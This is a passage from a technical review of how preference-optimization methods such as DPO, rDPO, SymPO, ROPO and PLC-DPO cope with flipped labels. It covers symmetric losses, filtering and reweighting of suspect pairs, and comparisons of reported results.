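This check detects memorization fairly early, because the forward loss falls to the limit of 0.50 once a model fits every recorded label with a margin of only 0.74. But a model can memorize labels and still have a loss above the limit. If 90% of careful annotators agree on each pair, the entropy of the recorded labels is 0.57, so a training loss of 0.53 indicates memorization even though it is above 0.50.

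The limit can also be too high. Toner and Storkey prove that, for a given average flip rate, the entropy is greatest when every example has the same rate. If half the pairs have no flips and half have a 40% flip rate, the average rate is still 20%, but the entropy is only 0.34 when the true preferences are certain. Stopping at 0.50 would then cut off useful learning.

For a model that has learned the true preferences perfectly, the mean loss over a full pass of 4,000 pairs has a standard error of 0.009, so a value below 0.48 is hard to explain by chance. But in batches of 16, the same model's mean loss falls below 0.50 about 60% of the time.

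Toner and Storkey turn the limit into a training rule by minimizing the distance between the batch loss and H, which reverses the gradient whenever the loss falls below H. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped, this raised the accuracy of forward correction from 75.1% to 82.2%. It raised the accuracy of uncorrected training from 59.9% to 76.0%, so the rule alone helped about as much as forward correction alone. At 20% noise, forward correction gained two points on CIFAR-10 and lost about one on CIFAR-100. When they varied the assumed flip rate for two other losses, accuracy peaked near the true rate, with overfitting below it and underfitting above. A developer with small batches would do better to check the mean loss over a full pass and stop there, since the rule would reverse the gradient on more than half of the batches even for a model that has not overfit.

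## Symmetric losses that need no flip rate

Backward and forward correction both need an assumed flip rate, and assuming too high a rate pushes margins toward infinity. Symmetric losses don't need a flip rate, because random flips don't change which model minimizes them. However, a model trained with a symmetric loss learns which response is better but not by how much.

### Why the flip rate drops out

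A loss ℓ is symmetric if its values at z and −z always add up to the same constant K:

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K

Backward correction of such a loss can replace ℓ(−z) with K − ℓ(z):

ℓ̃(z) = [(1 − ε)·ℓ(z) − ε·(K − ℓ(z))] / (1 − 2ε)

ℓ̃(z) = [ℓ(z) − εK] / (1 − 2ε)

The corrected loss is the original loss multiplied by one constant and shifted by another. When ε is below one half, neither constant changes which model has the lowest loss, so a developer can skip the correction. Averaged over flips, the noisy risk is 1 − 2ε times the clean risk, plus εK, so the same model minimizes both. Unlike the theorem for forward correction, this result holds even if the model is too limited to give every pair its correct margin.

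The logistic loss lacks this property because it contains a penalty on large margins. The loss can be written as L(z) = ½[L(z) + L(−z)] − z/2, where z is the margin. The first part is constant in a symmetric loss, but in the logistic loss it grows as the margin moves away from zero. This penalty is the same whichever response the label favours, so flips leave it unchanged. They multiply the second part by 1 − 2ε, which weakens it relative to the penalty and shrinks the learned margins.

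The argument partly extends to flip rates that vary between pairs. Each pair's clean loss is then weighted by 1 − 2ε, where ε is that pair's flip rate. If half the pairs have no flips and half have a 40% flip rate, the noisy half counts a fifth as much. This doesn't overcorrect any pair, but training will favour the clean half when the model can't fit both.

These are the common symmetric losses, with the logistic loss for comparison:

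| Loss | Formula | Slope at z = −5 | Slope at z = 0 | Slope at z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^z) | 0.007 | 0.25 | 0.007 |
| Ramp | ½ − z/2, cut off at 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unhinged | 1 − z | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic (not symmetric) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.007 |

The sigmoid loss is an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0. The ramp loss also falls from 1 to 0, but in a straight line between margins of −1 and 1, and is flat outside that range. The unhinged loss is a straight line throughout.

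### The linear loss inside rDPO

Adding and subtracting c, which is ε/(1 − 2ε), in the rDPO formula gives

log(1 + e^(−z)) − c·z = log(1 + e^(−z)) + c·(1 − z) − c

Up to a constant, rDPO is the DPO loss plus c times the unhinged loss. The unhinged term offsets the shrinkage that label flips cause, but it also makes the margins grow without bound.

Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) introduced the unhinged loss in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* and proved that it is the only convex symmetric loss, apart from rescaled and shifted copies. If ℓ is convex and symmetric, then K − ℓ(z) = ℓ(−z) is also convex, so ℓ is both convex and concave and must be a straight line.

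They were responding to a 2010 theorem by Long and Servedio about linear models and convex losses that fall toward zero, such as the logistic loss. For any nonzero flip rate, there are datasets that are perfectly separable with clean labels but on which these losses do no better than random guessing, even with unlimited data.

A reward with two weights shows how this happens. Suppose the better response leads by (1, 0) on the two features in a quarter of the pairs, by (0.05, 0.25) in another quarter, and by (0.05, −0.05) in the remaining half. Any positive weights rank every pair correctly if the first is larger. With 20% of labels flipped, the average logistic loss for each group is lowest at a margin of 1.39. Weights of 28 and 0 would give the last two groups about that margin, but the first group would have a margin of 28 and a large loss on its flipped labels. The average loss over all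 pairs is lowest at weights of 1.64 and 2.60, which give half the pairs a margin of −0.05 and so rank them wrongly.

Minimizing the unhinged loss with a penalty on the squared size of the weights gives weights proportional to the average feature difference between preferred and rejected responses. Here that average is (0.29, 0.04), which ranks every pair correctly. Flips multiply the average by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction.

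Van Rooyen and colleagues tested the unhinged loss on samples of 800 points from a dataset of Long and Servedio's type. With 40% of labels flipped, the unhinged loss had an average error rate of 0%, while the hinge loss had an error rate of 42%. On the iris dataset at the same noise level, the error rates were 13% and 35%. But averaging can miss a good solution. On another dataset, the unhinged loss had an error rate of 19% even with clean labels, compared with 5% for the hinge loss.

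The unhinged loss has no minimum unless a penalty or a cap limits the margins. With a cap of B, the best margin is B for every preference, however slight. A penalty on the weights fixes their scale, and its strength doesn't affect the ranking, so a classifier doesn't need that strength tuned. In DPO, however, the scale determines how far the model moves from the reference model. If each step changes the margin by 0.1 times the loss's slope, a memorized pair reaches a margin of 100 after 1,000 steps with the unhinged loss, compared with about 35 with rDPO at ε̂ = 0.2.

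Strong regularization also gives ordinary losses some of this robustness. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that, as the penalty grows, the solution for any standard smooth convex loss approaches the unhinged solution in direction, because the loss is nearly linear around zero. DPO's margins start at zero, and while they all remain between −0.5 and 0.5, the loss's slope stays between 0.38 and 0.62, so a short run behaves much like one with the unhinged loss. This may be one reason brief DPO training tolerates flipped labels as well as it does.

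### What the bounded losses give up

The sigmoid and ramp losses are non-negative but not convex. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, note that no non-negative symmetric loss is convex. As a compromise, they propose the barrier hinge loss, which is convex but meets the symmetry condition only over part of its input range.

Both losses also flatten on pairs that the model gets badly wrong. If each step again moves the margin by 0.1 times the slope, raising a correctly labelled pair from a margin of −5 to zero takes about 1,600 steps with the sigmoid loss, compared with 590 under forward correction and 60 under DPO. With the ramp loss, the margin stays at −5 unless training on other pairs moves it. A developer who continues training an existing reward model should therefore be even more careful with these losses than with forward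 correction.

The sigmoid loss flattens at large margins, which keeps the noise in its gradient proportional to the signal. At ε = 0.2, the standard deviation that flips add to the loss's slope is 1.33 times the average slope at every margin. For rDPO, this ratio is also 1.33 at a margin of zero, but it rises to 100 at a margin of 5.

Neither loss measures the strength of a preference. If a share q of the recorded labels favours a response, the average sigmoid loss is q − (2q − 1)·σ(z). When q is above one half, this keeps falling as z grows, so the best margin is infinite for both near-ties and clear preferences. Clear preferences get larger margins in practice only because their margins grow faster during training. After 1,000 steps on clean labels, the margin is 1.9 for a 55% preference and 4.3 for a 90% preference, but the correct values are 0.20 and 2.20. With the ramp loss, all margins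 of at least 1 are equally good.

Symmetric losses also cannot recover the information that flips destroy. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that, under the unhinged loss, a model's excess risk (the amount by which its risk exceeds the lowest achievable) is 1/(1 − 2ε) times as large on clean labels as on noisy ones. If the excess risk on noisy labels shrinks as 1/√n, reaching a given excess risk on clean labels takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as it would without flips, the same factor as for rDPO.

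Symmetry doesn't prevent memorization either. When each pair has one label and its own margin, the sigmoid loss keeps falling as the margin grows toward that label, even if the label is wrong. After 1,000 steps, a memorized pair has a margin of 4.5, close to DPO's 4.6. The ramp loss has zero gradient once the margin reaches 1, which limits the margin's growth but doesn't correct the error.

### SymPO and its guarantee

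Symmetric preference optimization (SymPO), proposed by Nishimori and colleagues, replaces DPO's logistic loss with a symmetric loss ℓ and minimizes the average of ℓ(z), where z is the usual DPO margin. Developers who implement the ramp version should check the scale, because the paper's formula has a slope of ½ between −1 and 1, but its sample code omits the factor of ½, which has the same effect as doubling β.

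The theory has three steps:

- Recorded labels rank any two reward functions by their risk in the same order as clean labels would. This follows from the symmetry condition, together with the lemma that reduces order-dependent errors to a single flip rate.
- The reward with the lowest risk is "rank-preserving", which means that it scores one response above another whenever its true reward is higher. All the common symmetric losses satisfy the condition for this, called classification calibration: the best margin always has the sign of the majority preference.
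- A policy trained on a rank-preserving reward has a higher average true reward than the reference model.

The last step has a short proof for DPO-style training. Let w = π/π_ref be the trained model's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. Under the reference model, w averages 1, so the gain in true reward equals the covariance between w and the true reward. If better responses always have larger ratios, the covariance is positive, and so is the gain.

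The proof requires that a majority of careful annotators prefer the response with the higher true reward, that every possible pair can appear in the data, and that the reference model gives every response some probability. It also assumes that error rates don't depend on the responses. Nishimori and colleagues point out that real annotators make more mistakes when the responses are similar, and that the guarantee is asymptotic and doesn't fully extend to finite samples.

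Because the sigmoid loss is lowest at infinite margins, a policy that fully minimized it would always give the top-ranked response. That is ideal if the ranking is right, but with a few thousand noisy labels, the top-ranked response may be the one the model overrates most.

### Pairs of digits

Nishimori and colleagues first tested the losses on pairs of handwritten digits, with the digit as the true reward. They drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, flipped a known share, and trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 pairs for 100 epochs. The 2025 version of the paper gives these rates of picking the larger digit in 1,000 test pairs, averaged over five runs:

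| Labels flipped | Logistic | Hinge | Unhinged | Sigmoid | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 89.4% | 77.7% | 91.2% | 92.2% |
| 10% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 76.9% | 88.9% | 89.9% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| 30% | 66.2% | 66.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% | 82.2% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 57.6% | 61.6% | 68.8% | 70.8% |

The bounded losses perform best at every noise level, even with no flips, partly because labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model are already noisy. When two digits differ by 1, the label favours the larger only 73% of the time. If all digits are equally common, about 9% of the labels favour the smaller digit before any are flipped.

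The logistic results look like memorization. With both sources of error included, the share of training labels that correctly identify the larger digit falls from 91% with no flips to 58% with 40% flipped. The logistic loss's test accuracy stays within about two percentage points of that share throughout, which is about what a network would score if it copied the label of a similar training pair.

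The comparison is made at the end of a long run, which favors losses that resist memorization. In the odd-and-even digit experiment by Lu and colleagues, uncorrected training lost much of its accuracy after its best pass, so early stopping might have closed much of the gap here too. The comparison also omits backward and forward correction. The difference between ramp and sigmoid is small relative to the variation across runs, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.6 points at 40% noise.

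The journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes SymPO as competitive with or better than existing robust methods when noise is high.

### Trouble in deep networks

Older experiments were much less favourable. When Patrini and colleagues trained deep networks with the unhinged loss and a penalty on every layer's weights, too weak a penalty kept training from converging, and too strong a penalty gave very poor solutions. The sigmoid loss reached a plateau too early. Both became usable only after they added a batch normalization layer just before the loss, which rescales the network's outputs to a standard range. Even then, the results were mixed:

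| Data and wrong labels | Uncorrected | Unhinged | Sigmoid | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 10% spread evenly, small network | 84.6% | 76.9% | 80.2% | 85.3% |
| Reviews, 10% spread evenly, recurrent network | 85.2% | 69.7% | 77.6% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% spread evenly | 86.6% | 86.5% | 69.6% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% spread evenly | 57.9% | 47.5% | 47.6% | 64.0% |
| Reviews, 40% of one class, small network | 58.1% | 72.9% | 72.8% | 80.9% |

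Neither symmetric loss beat uncorrected training when the noise was light and evenly spread. Both helped a lot on the reviews with heavy one-sided noise, though forward correction with the true error rates helped more. Accuracy on the recurrent network with 10% noise had a standard deviation of about 15 points across runs, so some runs must have failed badly.

The digit-pair results don't contradict these findings. Nishimori and colleagues also used batch normalization in their network and clipped its scores to between −20 and 20, so no margin could exceed 40. Without flips, the unhinged loss was still 12 points behind the logistic loss.

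The unhinged loss is a poor choice for DPO, which calculates the margin directly from log-probabilities and doesn't normalize it before applying the loss. The bounded losses are safer because their slopes are steepest at a margin of zero, where every DPO run starts. Nishimori and colleagues used only the two bounded losses when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and both did at least as well as DPO.

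### Mixing the logistic and sigmoid losses

*A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021), a review, warns that symmetric losses can be hard to optimize and don't give reliable confidence estimates. One remedy it mentions is to combine a symmetric loss with a non-symmetric one. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, do this for preference data. Their full method, robust preference optimization, also filters out suspect pairs, but its loss works on its own:

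4α/(1 + α)² · [log(1 + e^(−z)) + α/(1 + e^z)]

This is the DPO loss plus α times the sigmoid loss, scaled so that its steepest slope is 1. rDPO also adds a symmetric loss to the DPO loss, but the one added here is bounded. With α = 14, the value in the paper's main experiments, the slope peaks near a margin of zero, falls to 0.27 at a margin of −5 and levels off at about 0.25 as the margin becomes more negative. A label that strongly contradicts the model therefore keeps about a quarter of the maximum influence, whereas under DPO it keeps nearly all and under the sigmoid loss alone almost none. At a margin of 5, the slope is 0.025, compared with 0.340 for rDPO at ε̂ = 0.2.

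Liang and colleagues keep some of the logistic loss because it leads to less extreme probabilities and its stronger weighting may help on clean data. It also gives the average loss a finite minimum whenever some of the labels for a comparison disagree. But the sigmoid part still exaggerates preferences, by an amount that depends on the flip rate. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives these predictions for α = 14:

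| True preference | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 79% | 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 98% | 94% | 81% |
| 95% | 99.6% | 97% | 87% |

So a developer can train with this loss without knowing ε, but can't read the strength of a preference from the margins without it.

Liang and colleagues also tested the loss without filtering, on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. With 40% of labels flipped, the model trained with this loss won 86.3% of comparisons against a fixed older model, compared with 82.7% for the model trained with DPO. With 20% flipped, the figures were 87.6% and 86.2%. Without added flips, they were 89.2% and 90.6%, but that DPO figure came from an existing model that another team had trained.

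Varying α between 6 and 30 had little effect. Smaller values did better on dialogue and larger ones on summarization. Liang and colleagues suggest that wrong labels do more harm in summarization because it is the more objective task.

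## Removing, reweighting or relabelling suspect pairs

Flipped labels raise the number of pairs that training needs, whichever loss a developer chooses. Sample selection is meant to reduce that number by finding mislabelled pairs and then dropping them, giving them less weight or reversing their labels. Developers usually suspect a label when the model's prediction differs from it, but the predictions of a model trained on a few thousand pairs are often wrong.

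### Why a high loss marks a suspect

Networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones. Correct labels share patterns, so a training step on one pair also lowers the loss on others. A random flip contradicts the pattern, so the network has to memorize it separately. Flipped pairs therefore tend to have higher losses partway through training. Researchers developed this idea for image classification. Liang and colleagues note that the ordinary loss is widely used in that field to pick out wrong labels.

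Preferences are harder to predict than image classes. Suppose a model has learned from other pairs, and its mistakes are unrelated to the flips. A developer has 1,000 pairs with ε = 0.2 and drops every pair whose label the model disagrees with:

| Model's true accuracy | Pairs dropped | Flips among dropped pairs | Flips among remaining pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 440 | 27% | 14% |
| 70% | 380 | 37% | 10% |
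| 80% | 320 | 50% | 6% |
| 95% | 230 | 83% | 1% |

A good image classifier may reach 95% accuracy. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports a DPO model that agreed with 64% of the test labels on HH-RLHF, which corresponds to a true accuracy of 70% if 15% of those labels are wrong. At that accuracy, most of the dropped pairs have correct labels. These correctly labelled pairs are hard for the model, and their losses look the same as those of pairs with flipped labels.

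Liang and colleagues prove that small prediction errors can stop DPO's loss from separating correct labels from flipped ones. If 60% of careful annotators prefer a response and ε = 0.3, the best DPO model gives a correct label a probability of 54% and a flipped one 46%. If each prediction is off by four percentage points toward 50%, the two labels have the same loss. For the sigmoid loss, whose best predictions are 100% and 0%, they calculate that the errors would have to reach 50 points. Changing only the loss used to sort the pairs has no effect, because the logistic loss, the sigmoid loss and ROPO's mixture of the two all fall as the margin grows and so rank one model's pairs in the same order. A robust loss therefore improves the filter only if it trains a better model.

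A single short run also leaves little time to distinguish flipped labels from correct ones. Every DPO margin starts at zero, so at first all pairs have the same loss. One pass over 4,000 pairs in batches of 64 takes 63 steps, and by the end the model has been trained on every label that its losses are meant to check. A small dataset makes it practical to train on four fifths of the pairs, score the remaining fifth, and repeat until every pair has a loss from a model that was not trained on it. Okabe and colleagues used the same rotation to estimate the flip rate.

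### What a filter is worth

Flips multiply the number of pairs needed by roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)², so n noisy pairs have an effective sample size of about n(1 − 2ε)² clean pairs. At ε = 0.3, 1,000 noisy pairs are equivalent to about 160 clean ones.

Suppose a filter removes 240 of the 300 flipped pairs (80%) and 70 of the 700 correct pairs (10%). The remaining 690 pairs have a flip rate of 8.7% and an effective size of about 471, almost three times the original. A filter that removes 30% of the pairs at random leaves 700 pairs, still with a flip rate of 30%, and an effective size of 112.

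By the same formula, dropping a small group of suspect pairs raises the effective size if more than ¼ + ε/2 of them are flips, which is 35% at ε = 0.2 and 40% at ε = 0.3. Reversing their labels is better than dropping them if the share exceeds ¾ − ε/2, which is 65% and 60% at the same values of ε. In the example, 77% of the 310 removed pairs are flips. Reversing all 310 labels would leave 1,000 pairs with a 13% flip rate and an effective size of 548. If an annotator with a 5% error rate relabelled them instead, the effective size would be about 721.

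A developer can check a filter by relabelling 50 of the pairs it selects. The estimated share of flipped labels then has a standard error of about seven percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a good filter from a useless one.

This arithmetic wrongly treats the remaining pairs as a fair sample of the original ones. In the table, dropping the pairs whose labels disagree with the 70%-accurate model raises the effective size from 360 to 403. But the model gets 300 of the 1,000 pairs wrong. The filter drops the 240 of these that have correct labels and keeps the 60 whose flipped labels match the model's mistakes. If the mistakes have a common cause, such as a preference for long answers, every remaining label on those pairs supports it. All the remaining labels agree with the model's predictions, so training on them can make the model more confident but cannot correct it.

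Filtering also distorts near-ties. If 55% of annotators prefer one response and the filter drops the labels from the other 45%, a slight preference looks unanimous, and the model learns too large a margin between the two responses.

### Dropping pairs between passes

ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, alternates training with filtering:

1. Train on the current pairs with the mixed logistic and sigmoid loss.
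2. Calculate every pair's loss and drop the 20% with the highest.
3. For each dropped pair, generate three new responses to the prompt. Pair each one with both original responses, labelling the original as better, and add the pair with the lowest loss to the dataset.
4. Train again on the new set.

Alternating between training and filtering provably converges, because neither step raises the total loss on the retained pairs. This doesn't guarantee that the retained labels are correct, since the model can also lower the loss by memorizing flipped labels.

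On TL;DR, a set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, 60% of the pairs that a Llama-2-7B model trained with ROPO's loss would drop had flipped labels, compared with about 34% for DPO. The benefit of dropping these pairs depends on how many labels in the dataset are wrong. If 20% are flipped, ROPO's selection would raise the effective size of 1,000 pairs from 360 to 512, while DPO's would leave it at 359. If 40% are flipped, DPO's selection would be worse than dropping pairs at random.

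The gains from filtering are modest. Liang and colleagues added the filter to their loss on UltraFeedback Binarized, a set of comparisons on 64,000 prompts scored by GPT-4. This raised Mistral-7B's win rate against an older model by less than one point with no added label flips or with 20% of labels flipped, and by 1.7 points with 40% flipped. The test had 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.1 points. At 40% noise, switching from DPO to their loss had raised the win rate by twice as much as filtering did, although they call filtering the most effective part of ROPO. Generating new responses raised the win rate by 1.6 points without added flips and lowered it by 0.4 points at 40% noise.

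With 20% of TL;DR labels flipped, training Llama-2-7B with ROPO raised its win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries from 58.4% after one pass to 78.0% after three, while with DPO it fell from 42.4% to 39.2%. The paper doesn't separate the effect of filtering from the effects of ROPO's other components on this dataset.

Two of ROPO's choices need care on small datasets. First, it drops a fixed share of pairs. If only 5% of 1,000 labels are wrong, even a perfect filter that drops 200 pairs lowers the effective size from 810 to 800. Second, it assumes that new responses are worse than both originals, which becomes less true as the model improves.

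### Giving suspects less weight

Reweighting keeps every pair but reduces the influence of those with high losses. Dr.DPO, from Wu and colleagues, does this by changing how the losses in a batch are averaged:

loss = −β′ · log( average of σ(z)^(1/β′) )

Each pair's DPO gradient gets a weight proportional to σ(z)^(1/β′). For two pairs with DPO losses of 0.1 and 1.0, the weights are 1.42 and 0.58 at the default β′ = 1. At β′ = 0.1 they are 2.0 and almost zero. The formula shifts weight toward the pairs that the model already fits. Wu and colleagues derive it from distributionally robust optimization, which normally does the reverse and prepares a model for the least favourable version of its data.

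At β′ = 1, Dr.DPO is closely related to the sigmoid loss. The average of σ(z) is one minus the average sigmoid loss, so both losses have the same minimizer over a full dataset. Dr.DPO therefore needs no flip rate, but its best margins are infinite even for slight preferences. The two losses also performed similarly in an experiment by Qu and colleagues, who trained DPO with a fixed weight of σ(z), which gives the sigmoid loss's gradient. On TL;DR with 20%, 30% and 40% of labels flipped, the weighted DPO beat ordinary DPO in 55.0%, 61.5% and 49.4% of comparisons, compared with 55.4%, 60.9% and 49.6% for Dr.DPO.

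Dr.DPO's loss reduces to the ordinary DPO loss when a batch contains only one pair, because the logarithm cancels the exponential. A developer who processes one pair at a time and adds up the gradients is therefore training with ordinary DPO.

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF, which has about 170,000 dialogues by their count. With 40% of labels flipped, Dr.DPO ranked 58.8% of test pairs correctly, compared with 55.2% for DPO. GPT-4 preferred Dr.DPO's answers to the dataset's preferred responses in 61.7% of comparisons, compared with 49.0% for DPO's answers. Dr.DPO's KL divergence from the reference model was slightly lower (7.96 against 8.32), so the improvement didn't come from moving further from that model. Their theoretical guarantee is weak for small datasets. With 4,000 pairs and losses between 0 and 5, lowering β′ from 1 to 0.5 makes the error bound about 24 times as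 large.

Qu and colleagues learn the weights instead of fixing them, and do so without clean labels. Their method, PACMR-DPO, uses a small network that takes the difference and the sum of a pair's two implicit rewards and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. Every ten training steps, they update this network as follows:

1. Take a trial step on a batch, using the current weights.
2. Translate the prompts of other pairs into Chinese and back, leaving the responses unchanged.
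3. Keep the pairs on which the model gives one response a probability of at least 60%, and measure how well its preferences on the translated prompts match those on the originals.
4. Adjust the weighting network so that a trial step would improve the match.

Comparing a model's preferences before and after translation tests whether the model is consistent, not whether it is right. A model that always prefers longer answers would also pass. For a model trained on HH-RLHF without added flips, the preferences that passed the 60% threshold matched the dataset's labels in 76% of cases, but translation left 97% of them unchanged, so most of the mistakes must have survived translation.

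The experiments used 92,858 TL;DR pairs and 152,124 HH-RLHF pairs, with one pass over each dataset. At 20% noise on TL;DR, the average weight was 0.72 for correct pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones. At 40% noise on HH-RLHF, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the network barely distinguished them, and Qu and colleagues suggest that one pass may not be enough. GPT-5.1 preferred the method's TL;DR summaries to DPO's in 61 to 62% of comparisons at all three noise levels. On HH-RLHF, the rates were 65%, 74% and 41%. Many comparisons were ties, so even at 41% the method won far more often than it lost.

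They also trained the weighting network on a few hundred carefully checked pairs, 256 for TL;DR and 512 for HH-RLHF. The results were similar, except that win rates were clearly lower at 20% noise. A developer who has such a set can skip the translation, but the set should cover the same kinds of prompt as the training data.

### Reversing labels

A flipped label is useful evidence once someone has identified it. PLC-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, estimates during training whether each label is clean, flipped or tied. After a warm-up with ordinary DPO, each step works like this:

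1. Subtract the running average margin from each pair's margin and divide by the running standard deviation.
2. Convert the result into three weights that add up to one. High values favour "clean", low values "flipped", and values near zero "tied".
3. Use these weights to combine the DPO loss, the DPO loss for the opposite label, and a loss that pulls the margin toward zero.
4. Blend the result with the ordinary DPO loss, which counts for more when none of the three weights dominates.

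Subtracting the average margin can make a pair look flipped even when the model agrees with its label. If the average margin is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a pair with a margin of 0.5 is one standard deviation below average. With equal starting weights for the three cases, its "flipped" weight would be 91%. When Cho and colleagues reversed only 5% of UltraFeedback's labels, the average "flipped" weight was 26%. Some of that excess may be justified, since a separate reward model disagreed with 23% of the dataset's original labels.

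When 20% of labels were flipped at random, a flipped pair got a higher "flipped" weight than an unaltered pair in 73% of possible comparisons. In a harder test that reversed difficult pairs, the figure was 29% at 5% noise, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and 59% at 30% noise.

Even a detector with an AUC of 73% is a weak filter. If the scores of flipped and correct pairs follow normal distributions with equal spread, dropping the 20% most suspect of 1,000 pairs at ε = 0.2 raises the effective size only from 360 to about 406. Carefully relabelling 200 random pairs would raise it to 436, and carefully relabelling the 200 suspects would raise it to about 561. A weak detector is therefore most useful for deciding which pairs to send to an annotator.

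PLC-DPO still performed well overall, winning 60.5% of comparisons against DPO trained on the same data, averaged over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. The next-best method won 55.5%. Cho and colleagues trained for one pass on datasets that included UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 pairs. In a smaller test, removing the option to reverse labels lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%, and removing the warm-up and the blending with DPO lowered it to 48.9%.

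The warm-up is too short for small datasets. It covers 7% of training, which is four steps in one pass over 4,000 pairs with batches of 64, while the running averages need about 50 steps to adjust. Cho and colleagues argue that on extremely small datasets the weights stay near neutral and the method reverts to DPO. But dividing by the standard deviation can turn tiny margins into weights far from neutral, unless the deviation falls below a fixed minimum. In their test with 20% of labels flipped, lengthening the warm-up to 30% of training raised the average win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%, so a small dataset probably needs a warm-up at least that long.

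FA-DPO, from Xu and colleagues, uses logistic regression to predict each pair's flip rate, ε, from length, perplexity and implicit reward, then applies forward correction with that rate. At a margin of zero, the size of a pair's slope is (1 − 2ε)/2, so the pair has full influence when its flip rate is zero and none at 50%. Above 50%, training favours the opposite response, which in effect reverses the label. If the flip rates are right, weights proportional to 1 − 2ε are the best possible by the effective-size measure.

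Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on about 42,000 UltraFeedback pairs, after removing near-ties, and on 42,500 pairs from HH-Golden, a version of HH-RLHF with better preferred responses. With 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO ranked 70.8% of UltraFeedback test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for DPO. On HH-Golden, FA-DPO ranked 98.8% correctly and DPO ranked 58.6% correctly.

These results are for errors that follow a pattern the method can learn. The simulation reversed a label whenever a logistic model of similar features gave a flip probability of at least 80%. Once FA-DPO had learned that rule, it could recover almost every label, but random flips have no rule to learn. The test without added flips is more informative about natural errors. In that test, FA-DPO raised accuracy on UltraFeedback from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate matched DPO's at about 67%.

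The flip model has only six features and a constant, so it can be fitted on a few thousand pairs, but it needs a reasonable preference model first. On HH-Golden with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97 to 99% with a warm-up and 77 to 85% without one.

### Correcting the loss after filtering

Filtering rarely removes every flip, so a developer may still want a robust or corrected loss, but must first re-estimate the flip rate. In the example with 1,000 pairs, filtering lowers the rate from 30% to 8.7%. The factor ε/(1 − 2ε), which sets the strength of rDPO's linear reward, should then fall from 0.75 to 0.11. If the developer keeps ε̂ = 0.3 and preferences are definite, the average rDPO loss eventually falls by 0.53 for each unit increase in the margin, so it has no minimum.

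After filtering, estimates of the remaining flip rate based on the model's predictions are unreliable, because the filter has kept the labels that the model agrees with. A relabelled random sample still works. If the developer relabelled 400 random pairs before filtering and didn't use the new labels to build the filter, about 276 of them will remain, giving an estimate of 8.7% with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 13%. The 124 that the filter dropped show how many of its suspects were really flips.

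The flipped labels that remain after filtering are concentrated on pairs where the model is wrong, so even an exact average rate describes them badly. Correcting with a single rate would overcorrect most pairs and could not repair the rest. ROPO avoids this problem by combining its filter with a loss that needs no rate. None of the papers discussed here tests a filter followed by rDPO with a newly estimated rate. Until someone does, it is safer after filtering to use a value of ε̂ near the bottom of the new interval, or a loss that needs no rate.

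## Comparing the methods on preference data

Three studies have trained language models with several of these losses on the same noisy data, and they disagree about backward correction. In two of them rDPO clearly beats DPO, and in the other it makes no difference. The losses themselves differ in how much weight they give a pair at each margin. For ε = 0.2, the weights in the gradient are:

| Loss | z = −5 | z = 0 | z = 5 |
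|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.993 | 0.500 | 0.007 |
| rDPO | 1.327 | 0.833 | 0.340 |
| cDPO | 0.793 | 0.300 | −0.193 |
| Forward correction (UDPO) | 0.020 | 0.300 | 0.005 |
| Sigmoid (SymPO) | 0.007 | 0.250 | 0.007 |

A negative weight means that training lowers the margin, as cDPO does once the margin passes 1.39.

Every DPO-style run starts at z = 0, where rDPO gives each pair 1.7 times DPO's weight and 3.3 times the sigmoid loss's. At ε = 0.4, rDPO's starting weight is 2.5, five times DPO's. Switching from DPO to rDPO under plain gradient descent therefore also raises the effective learning rate. Constant factors have little effect under AdamW, so the relative weights of pairs matter more. DPO gives most weight to pairs that the model gets wrong, while forward correction and the sigmoid loss give most weight to those it is unsure of. rDPO weights pairs more evenly. At ε = 0.4, all its weights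 lie between 2 and 3, so it is almost the same as the unhinged loss.

### Film reviews and the first dialogue results

The earliest of the three studies, by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), used film reviews and reversed 40% of the preference labels. They had GPT2-large write four reviews for each opening and kept the pairs whose sentiment scores differed by more than 0.1. They trained on 10,000 pairs for about 1.6 passes with β = 0.1. At the end of training, new reviews from rDPO scored 0.99 on average, compared with 0.90 for the hinge loss, 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.82 for IPO.

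DPO's scores have a reported standard deviation of 0.32, almost the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.88, so nearly every review must have scored close to 0 or close to 1. About 12% of DPO's reviews were negative, compared with about 17% of cDPO's and almost none of rDPO's. Label smoothing did better in a reward model. Optimizing against a smoothed reward model gave an average score of 0.87, about midway between the results for the ordinary and backward-corrected reward models.

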